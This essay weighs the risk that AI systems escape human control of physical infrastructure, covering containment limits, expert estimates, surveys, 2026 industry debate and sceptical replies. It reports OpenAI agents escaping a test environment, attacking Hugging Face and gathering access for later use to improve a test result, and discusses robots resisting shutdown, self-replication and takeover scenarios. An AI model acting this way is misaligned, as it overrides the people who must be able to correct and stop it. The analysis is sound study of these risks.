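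Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, apply a similar idea to software. They recommend limiting an AI system's deployment context (where people use it and for what), its affordances (the tools and connections available to it) and its permissions (what it may do with them). At the pumping station, the utility might connect the agent to the pumps but not to the alarms, and let it choose pump speeds only within a fixed range. Stix and colleagues would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

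Stix and colleagues favour these limits because they can be applied without knowing exactly which abilities make an AI dangerous. The limits are technically easy to apply, but they make the agent less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and military pressure to weaken them over time. They also think a more advanced AI might persuade people to grant it more access, or get round the limits by itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their test environment. An AI would find it harder to get round a missing physical connection than a permission enforced by software.

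### Making society harder to defeat

All of these measures limit particular machines or AI systems. Nintil's essay argues for making society as a whole more resilient too, because people can change the odds that an AI would win a conflict with them. It recommends better computer security, stronger defences against engineered diseases, and coordination among the owners of large data centres. It also suggests detailed exercises that simulate an AI takeover, and RAND later ran a similar exercise.

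Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed the essay, objected that this is like dealing with the risks of self-driving cars by building taller highway barriers. He argued that making the AI safer should cost far less than rebuilding everything it could damage. Nintil accepts that making one system safer is cheaper, other things being equal, but replies that some people will build dangerous AI on purpose. Also, if a misaligned AI could easily take over the world, an obedient AI could do the same on its owner's orders, and better alignment would not prevent that.

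Vendrov's comparison is a good argument against trying to protect everything, but a much weaker one against cheap measures that have other uses. Keeping the pumping station's old computer, or a crew who can close breakers by hand, would also help after a storm, a faulty update or an attack by people, so a town can justify paying for these without deciding how likely a hostile AI is.

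## Who holds this concern today, and how likely do they think it is?

A government deciding whether to slow AI development has to judge how likely a hostile AI is, so the views of the people who know most about AI matter. Many of them are worried, including some who sell it. But they usually talk about losing control of AI in general, and when they mention weapons or power grids, they are often thinking of people misusing AI.

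### Hinton, Russell and the paper in *Science*

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, did much of the early work on neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. In December 2024, he told BBC radio that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10–20%. He has said that he would put the risk above 50% if he relied only on his own judgement, but lowers the figure because other experts are less worried. If those experts also adjust their figures towards his, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

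In his Nobel banquet speech, Hinton described two dangers. People might soon use AI to create viruses and to build weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. Later, people might create digital beings more intelligent than themselves, and he said that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control". The weapons are physical systems, but he presented them as something people would use. He didn't link the second danger to any particular kind of machine.

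Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses a physical example. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee when it's off. This is a simple version of Bostrom's argument about power. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. A robot that isn't sure you want coffee can treat your hand on the switch as evidence that you don't, so it has a reason to let you switch it off. His argument is about how engineers should design AI, and it doesn't depend on any particular probability of catastrophe.

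*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, was led by Bengio and had 24 other authors, including Hinton and Russell. It covers both main routes to losing control of physical systems. AI systems might copy themselves across the world's servers to avoid human intervention and, in an open conflict, use weapons, including biological ones. They might also gain control without plotting, because companies, governments and armies could give them critical roles for the sake of efficiency. Bengio and his co-authors thought that people might lose control irreversibly and that this could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They gave no probability, but they asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By one estimate, only 1–3% of AI publications at the time were about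 safety.

### "Unusually ambiguous"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, is the closest thing to an official scientific view, and it also gives no probability. According to Veiga's (2026) summary in the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, the report concludes that current systems show early signs of some of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, but not at levels that would make one possible. The report describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous". It was published in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it doesn't cover that incident.

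In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. Veiga reports that Coxon said Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10%. Both opinions come from the same company, so they are hardly independent.

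Coxon's figure is similar to Hinton's but covers a third of the time, so it implies a higher risk of about 27% over 30 years if the yearly chance stayed constant. Neither figure shows how AI would get the physical means to kill everyone, which RAND's researchers found to be the main difficulty.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

On 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is his view that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage.

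Most of the headlines came from his next forecast, a "worry" that a more capable swarm might be able to seize the whole internet within six to twelve months using a "persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more later if AI becomes more powerful without adequate safeguards.

Amodei's claim is narrower than "AI will take over the internet within a year", because he describes what a swarm might be able to do without estimating how likely it is to happen. The period he names runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he is right. The damage would be far above the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues start to count a loss of control as "Bounded", but well below their $2.26 trillion figure for AI systems that lock people out of electricity grids.

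Amodei also doesn't mention grids in his forecast. Ortutay adds that an internet takeover could mean attacks on electricity, water and transport, which is plausible, since even the faulty CrowdStrike update grounded flights. But a botnet that disrupts a water utility won't control the pumps for long if staff can disconnect them and run them by hand.

Amodei is more explicit about physical systems in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, where he writes that the most advanced models could disrupt critical infrastructure. He also fears that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. In that scenario the army remains under human control, but the government has too much of that control and the public too little.

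### Doubts about the forecast

John Thickstun told Ortutay that a takeover of the internet was unlikely any time soon. He thinks too few data centres could host the most capable models. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that one of these models could copy itself onto other systems. He agreed that things could then "get really out of hand", because people might shut a model down in one country only for it to reappear in another.

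Even Anthony Aguirre, who is much more worried, told Ortutay that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack into a hospital. He found it easier to imagine people using AI to attack critical infrastructure for ransom or political reasons. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harm done by algorithms, takes a similar position in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026). She accepts that AI could bring down the internet, but argues that agents are too unreliable for people to comfortably hand them energy grids and weapons, as the familiar story assumes.

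The weakest part of the forecast is probably its assumption that the next swarm will be just as misaligned. Misra and Guerrero-Saade blamed the July attack on carelessness, and OpenAI's own tests suggested that the instructions and software in its public product could make such behaviour much rarer. A more capable swarm might therefore behave much better, but one careless company would be enough to prove Amodei right.

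### Agreement to slow down, but not on how much

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026).

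However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, rather than being fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and that the right choices could make it "very small".

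If he is right, a single figure such as 10% leaves out the most useful information. Someone might expect a 2% chance of catastrophe if companies are careful and a 30% chance if they race. That person's overall figure would depend mostly on a guess about how companies will behave, and it would change if people took the warning seriously.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future AI. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

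The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's promised 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says the wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h, when the driver should stop the car. He supposes there might be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total.

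Also at the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Such a limit might delay an AI takeover, but it would do little about gradual delegation. The port in the earlier example could still replace its last crane driver with an AI that is superhuman only at moving containers.

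### What the companies have to gain

Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, asks why anyone should let Amodei decide how fast AI develops. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors that it could compete for $30 trillion in revenue. A company in the lead has less to lose if everyone slows down together. Trent goes further and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when the November essay came out, but shares rise for many reasons.

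These are good reasons to want outside evidence for what Amodei says, but they don't make it false. Commercial interests can also push the other way, since a company that sells AI to hospitals and utilities would normally want them to think AI is safe. Nor do commercial interests explain the views of people who gave something up to speak, such as Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and Hinton, who had left Google.

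### Beijing and Washington

In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference that people must keep AI from evading human control, according to Veiga. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned about AI models in general, saying that the most advanced ones already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language about existential risk.

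Trump was less concerned. Veiga reports that the day after Amodei's September essay, Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary. Three months earlier, he had ordered the US military to adopt AI faster. A government that sincerely fears losing control of AI may still automate its army if it fears a rival's army more.

### Should people ever hand over decisions?

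A public argument about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them began on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Some people inside Anthropic reportedly believed that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control".

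Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes AI governing society, which he distinguished from AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

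Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. But The Straits Times notes that Amodei didn't address his own earlier remarks, cited by Axios, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

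The distinction between governing and driving is clear for one car, because the passenger chooses the destination, elected governments write the traffic laws, and anyone who dislikes the service can take a bus. It is less clear for an AI agent that runs an electricity grid. During a shortage, the agent has to choose which districts lose power, which is part of its task but also the kind of decision people expect a government to answer for.

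The distinction would not prevent gradual disempowerment either. An AI that stacks containers, prices water or schedules repairs is only completing tasks, and no one votes to let it govern, but the port still ends up unable to run without it. Everyone quoted in this dispute opposes handing society over to AI, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. For physical systems, a more useful question is which tasks people must always be able to take back, and who will pay to keep that possible.

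### What surveys of researchers found

Prominent people may not be typical of their field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked about catastrophe in three ways and gave different versions to different respondents.

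| What respondents estimated the probability of | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

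The median estimates in the first and last rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine, which is the problem Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to correct. The inconsistency suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled estimate, and that a difference between 5% and 10% in such surveys means little.

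All three questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and none mentions physical systems. Only about 15% of invited researchers took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The answers are three years old and predate the incidents of 2026. A 2016 survey of 352 researchers also found a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, so by that measure opinion had moved little between the surveys, even though AI had changed enormously.

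Severin Field's smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), helps explain the spread. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bostrom's argument that power is useful for almost any goal. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to look up the arguments, so this doesn't show that reading them would change the least worried experts' minds.

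### Where the worried and the unworried part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out whether experts on AI are divided over the facts, what will happen, what causes what, or what matters. They used AI models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026 into separate premises. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones, and compared the reasoning behind each pessimistic conclusion with that behind each optimistic one. They then looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

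One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks people exaggerate catastrophic risks from AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The examples in the table come from LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments.

| Kind of premise | Example of a disagreement | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Could many well-behaved AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? | 28.6% | 40.1% |
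| Forecasts | Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about harm that nobody can undo? | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | None, because both consider extinction unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Differing definitions account for the rest of the disagreement. Experts on both sides disagree mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause. They spend much of their time discussing facts but seldom disagree about them.

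The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. That argument was easier to defend in 2018 than in 2026. Other optimists argued that because people design AI, it needn't have the dangerous drives that evolution gave animals.

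The percentages are less exact than they look, because podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts and a guest who made several arguments counted several times. AI models also classified the disagreements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check whether the classifications were correct.

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve gradually and whether good AI systems can repair the damage. These disagreements closely match the last two premises of the argument about physical control, since the first affects whether people can correct AI in time and the second affects whether a loss of control would last.

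More debate may not settle the disagreement over how likely this is. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics to discuss their reasons with each other over several weeks (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150 after each side had heard the other's best arguments.

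## Is the concern exaggerated or premature?

People who think the danger is exaggerated have different reasons, which can be grouped by the premise they deny. The argument has four premises: AI systems operate physical systems or can reach them, the AI systems' behaviour can depart from what people want, people can't correct it in time, and the loss of control lasts or spreads.

### Is AI a normal technology?

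Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but only over decades, with people in control throughout.

One argument that the concern is premature is that people usually take a long time to change how they work, even after a new method has been invented and built into products. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, production lines and training before they gained much.

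AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because their developers couldn't risk crashes while the cars learned. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

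Their other argument is that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted that kind of system with a power station. They answer Wiener's argument about speed by saying that few jobs need superhuman reactions, and that where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the fast part and people keep control of the whole plant. Competition needn't undermine this caution. Waymo was the most careful of four self-driving companies and the most successful, while Cruise took more risks and fell behind after regulators revoked its licence.

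If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the first premise is false for the most dangerous equipment, at least for decades, and the third is false for much of the other equipment.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is the fullest reply. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without going through their institutions. An engineer on a night shift could similarly type a plant's alarms into a chatbot that no manager has approved. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the chatbot can't turn a valve, and the AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in factories than in offices.

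Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions weaken their case more. They exclude military AI, the area governments are pushing hardest to automate. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they also accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and they name power grids among the poorly defended systems. Slow adoption may keep utilities from giving AI agents control of their pumps for a while, but it doesn't stop an agent from breaking into the pumps' existing controls.

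Careful companies also do well only if people can trace harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars, where a crash quickly damages the maker's reputation, with social media, where researchers still dispute cause and effect. A blackout is like a car crash, but the pumping station's shrinking fire reserve is more like social media, because nobody notices the harm until there is a fire.

Slow change also doesn't guarantee that people will be in control at the end of it. The port with no crane drivers lost them over several years. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay criticising the thesis, argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is like earlier technologies. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the thesis holds unless there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Two months later, Amodei said that AI was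 already helping to improve itself.

The thesis has held up well as a description of how people have used AI so far. Lee Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) finds that people have adopted generative AI in such an ordinary way that it is boring.

### Would an intelligent machine want to dominate anyone?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador deny the second premise, at least the version in which an AI system turns against people. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that the urge to dominate comes from a survival instinct, which humans evolved and AI did not. They add that intelligence is only a means to a goal and "does not provide the goal itself", as quoted in Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*. According to Business Insider, LeCun has since said that intelligence and the desire to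 dominate don't go together even in humans, and gave Albert Einstein as an example.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same distinction in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He adds that the machine people fear would have to be clever enough to take over the world yet too foolish to understand what its makers meant.

The best reply is that a goal may be enough to make a machine resist being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct or interest in power. Russell made this argument to LeCun in an online exchange in 2019, using his example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 point for bringing the coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves people alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it first locks that person out of the room, its expected score is 1, so a robot that only maximises its score will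 lock the door.

LeCun answered that anyone clever enough to build such a machine would know not to give it so crude a goal without safeguards. Its designers could subtract 0.05 points for locking anyone out. The robot would then expect 0.95 points for locking the door and 0.99 for leaving it open, so it would leave it open. But if the chance of being switched off rose to 10%, leaving the door open would be worth only 0.90, and the robot would lock it. The penalty works only if it is larger than the robot's expected loss from the risk of being switched off, and designers need a penalty for every harmful shortcut the robot might find. LeCun trusts engineers to add and adjust these safeguards as they go, but Russell doubts that they could think of all the shortcuts in time.

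In his point about foolishness, Pinker confuses knowing what people want with pursuing it. The pumping station's agent might understand that the town wants a fire reserve, but it runs the tank low anyway because its instructions cover only the water supply and the electricity bill.

Current AI systems don't fit either side's description very well. They learn from human writing, so they can pick up human motives without having evolved, which weakens the claim that AI has no source for a desire for power. For the same reason, they are rarely as single-minded as the coffee robot. The few OpenAI agents that gathered access for later use while pursuing a better test result are small-scale evidence for Russell's argument.

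The objection also doesn't refute most of the second premise, because a machine can fail to do what people want without having desires of its own, as Waymo's stranded taxis did.

### Philosophers on the missing steps

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that supporters of the argument have assumed some of its most important steps. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he criticises the idea of an intelligence explosion that Good described. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers the industry needed to keep doubling chip density had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s.

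Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI's research speed grows faster than the amount of research each improvement needs. Suppose each generation of AI does research 50% faster than the last, and the first improvement takes six months. If each improvement needs twice as much research as the one before, the second takes 6 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 8 months and the third nearly 11. AI keeps getting better, but more and more slowly. If each improvement needs only 20% more research, the second takes 6 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 4.8 months and the third 3.8, and the total never exceeds 30 months, however many generations there are. Something else, such as a shortage of chips, would presumably end the series sooner. Nobody knows the two rates well enough to say which case is closer to the truth, and Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion should therefore provide much better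 evidence than they have.

If he is right, the third premise becomes less likely, because slower progress gives people more time to notice and fix problems. But several versions of the argument don't need an explosion. Karnofsky's version assumes hundreds of millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, and the agent that replaces the port's crane drivers is good only at moving containers.

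In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad addresses the second premise by arguing that the leading attempts to prove mathematically that artificial agents will tend to seek power don't succeed. His argument seems right, and it fits Gallow's finding that the biases in such agents are fairly weak. Experiments are still needed to test whether trained systems seek power in practice.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two different senses. A machine would need general intelligence to outthink humanity at everything, and that presumably includes the ability to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. But it would have to lack that ability to pursue a foolish goal forever, which would make it just a very good tool. One objection is that someone can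 question a goal and still keep it, as a football fan may realise that the result makes no difference to anything and still care who wins. Müller and Cannon accept that AI without this ability could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, which may be enough to justify concern about AI that controls a power grid.

### Could anything prove the worriers wrong?

Sceptics also complain that the argument can't be tested, because its proponents can count bad behaviour by an AI system as confirmation and still say that a system that behaves well may be waiting for a chance to misbehave.

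Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, so more observation would remove little of it. They also reject cost-benefit calculations for AI policy that use risk estimates such as 10%, because those estimates are based on neither past cases nor a precise model.

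The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are not much better founded than forecasts about AI. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The AI Futures Project also cites early March 2020, when some people dismissed the idea of a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. It argues that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if we were certain to be safe. This is a good point about policy, but the COVID-19 case is a single, well-chosen example and doesn't show how often such warnings come true.

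A fairer response to the complaint is to test each premise separately. Palisade Research tested whether a model would interfere with a robot's off switch, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could attack a simulated industrial plant. Either experiment could have produced evidence against the premise it tested, and many trials did. The complaint is strongest against the fourth premise, because people can practise recovering one plant or one city's electricity, but they can't run a trial in which humanity permanently loses control of its machines.

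To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Robert de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August 2026, AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human ones on a standard test, and AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. A year earlier, he had written that AI forecasters couldn't compete. By November, Scott Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equalled or beat top humans. Matching humans doesn't refute the prediction, but it has come close to failing much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor probably expected.

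It is uncertain whether a clear win for AI would change the minds of people who see AI as normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) observes that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". This also applies to people who worry about AI.

### Does the worry distract from present harms?

Some critics focus less on whether the argument is sound than on how it benefits the companies that repeat it. Cory Doctorow (2026), in *The ordinariness of evil*, argues that whenever AI executives worry about the terrible potential of their products, they are also boasting that the products have potential. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

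Ball's claim doesn't fit the history. Butler worried about machines in 1863 and Wiener in 1960, and neither was promoting an AI company. Doctorow also calls AI mostly a novelty, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of open mathematics problems it has solved. Even if both are wrong on these points, they could still be right that the companies benefit from the fear.

The more serious version of the charge is that the concern draws attention away from other harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power are far more important than catastrophic risks. Regulators have limited staff, so working on hostile superintelligence leaves them less time for problems that are hurting people now.

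*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but much weaker evidence about how legislators divide their time or foundations their money.

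Some people who distrust the companies still think the danger is real. David Futrelle (2026), writing in the left-wing American magazine *The Nation*, sees the summer's incidents with AI agents as a reason to regulate the industry aggressively (*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*).

The objection that this concern is a distraction is compatible with all four premises, which could be true even if every company that repeated them did so for profit. It is still a useful warning about priorities, including those within this subject. For example, a water regulator who spends a year preparing for a rogue superintelligence might not notice that the last person who can start the pumps by hand is about to retire.

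### Overpopulation on Mars

Someone can accept all four premises and still think it is too early to act on them. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's main AI research team, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars yet, and by the time it becomes crowded, people will know far more about the problem.

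In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a distant danger can require work now. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he says, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on it. He also disagrees with Ng's comparison of concern about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Companies are spending enormous sums to build AI that matches or exceeds people, which Russell thinks is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

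The right time to start, Russell argues, depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives:

**latest safe start = date the danger arrives − time needed to prepare**

Preparation can take a long time for physical systems. The European Commission proposed the new Machinery Regulation in April 2021, and it applies from January 2027, almost six years later. It covers new machines, so if a factory keeps its equipment for 20 years, old machines could still be running 26 years after the proposal. If preparation takes 26 years and the danger arrives when AI no longer needs people, the time to start depends on when that happens. Timothy Lee's median estimate is about 2076, which would let governments safely wait until 2050. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen by early 2036, in which case governments should have started in 2010. Ng and Russell could therefore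 agree on how to calculate when to start and disagree only about the dates.

Some of the dangers are much nearer than that, because they don't require AI to stop needing people. AI controlled few machines outside factories when Ng made his comparison. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, and a fleet of them can already fail at the same time.

### What does it cost to wait, and what does it cost to act too soon?

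RAND argues for setting rules before companies deploy robots widely, because robots are cheaper to change while there are few of them. But at that stage people know least about what will go wrong. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980: nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is easy to change, and by the time the harms are obvious, it has become expensive to change.

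Adding a cheap safeguard early usually has a lower expected cost than waiting to see whether it is needed. Suppose a switch that physically disconnects a robot's battery costs $50 to fit in the factory and $500 to fit once the robot is in somebody's home, and companies will sell two million robots before anyone knows whether the switch is necessary. Fitting it in the factory would cost $100 million. Waiting would cost $1 billion if the switch proves necessary and nothing otherwise, so fitting it early is cheaper on average if there is more than a 10% chance that it is necessary. If waiting would also allow a failure that does $10 billion of damage, the threshold falls to about 0.9%.

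The same reasoning can count against measures with serious downsides. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars would eventually halve that number, a rule that delayed their spread by one year would lead to about 20,000 more deaths, so it would have to prevent something very bad to be justified.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned about burdensome measures, such as restricting who may build or release powerful AI. They think rivals, especially governments, can match the most advanced models within months, so the restrictions would have to grow harsher to keep working. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

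Restrictions might increase the danger to physical systems. If only two or three companies could supply AI, most plants would run on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Windows.

*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), prompted a 2026 essay in response. Thompson shares the essay's view that AI's economic effects have been ordinary so far. But the essay reports that he thinks AI's risks could justify "extraordinary" government action, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. The essay answers that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it acts on harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

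This is a sensible test, and many safeguards for machines pass it fairly easily. A law requiring battery switches would take effect before any harm occurred, but a legislature could enact it in the usual way, and the robot's manufacturer would bear the cost. An emergency order banning freely downloadable models would be much harder to justify under this test, because it would burden thousands of people who use them harmlessly.

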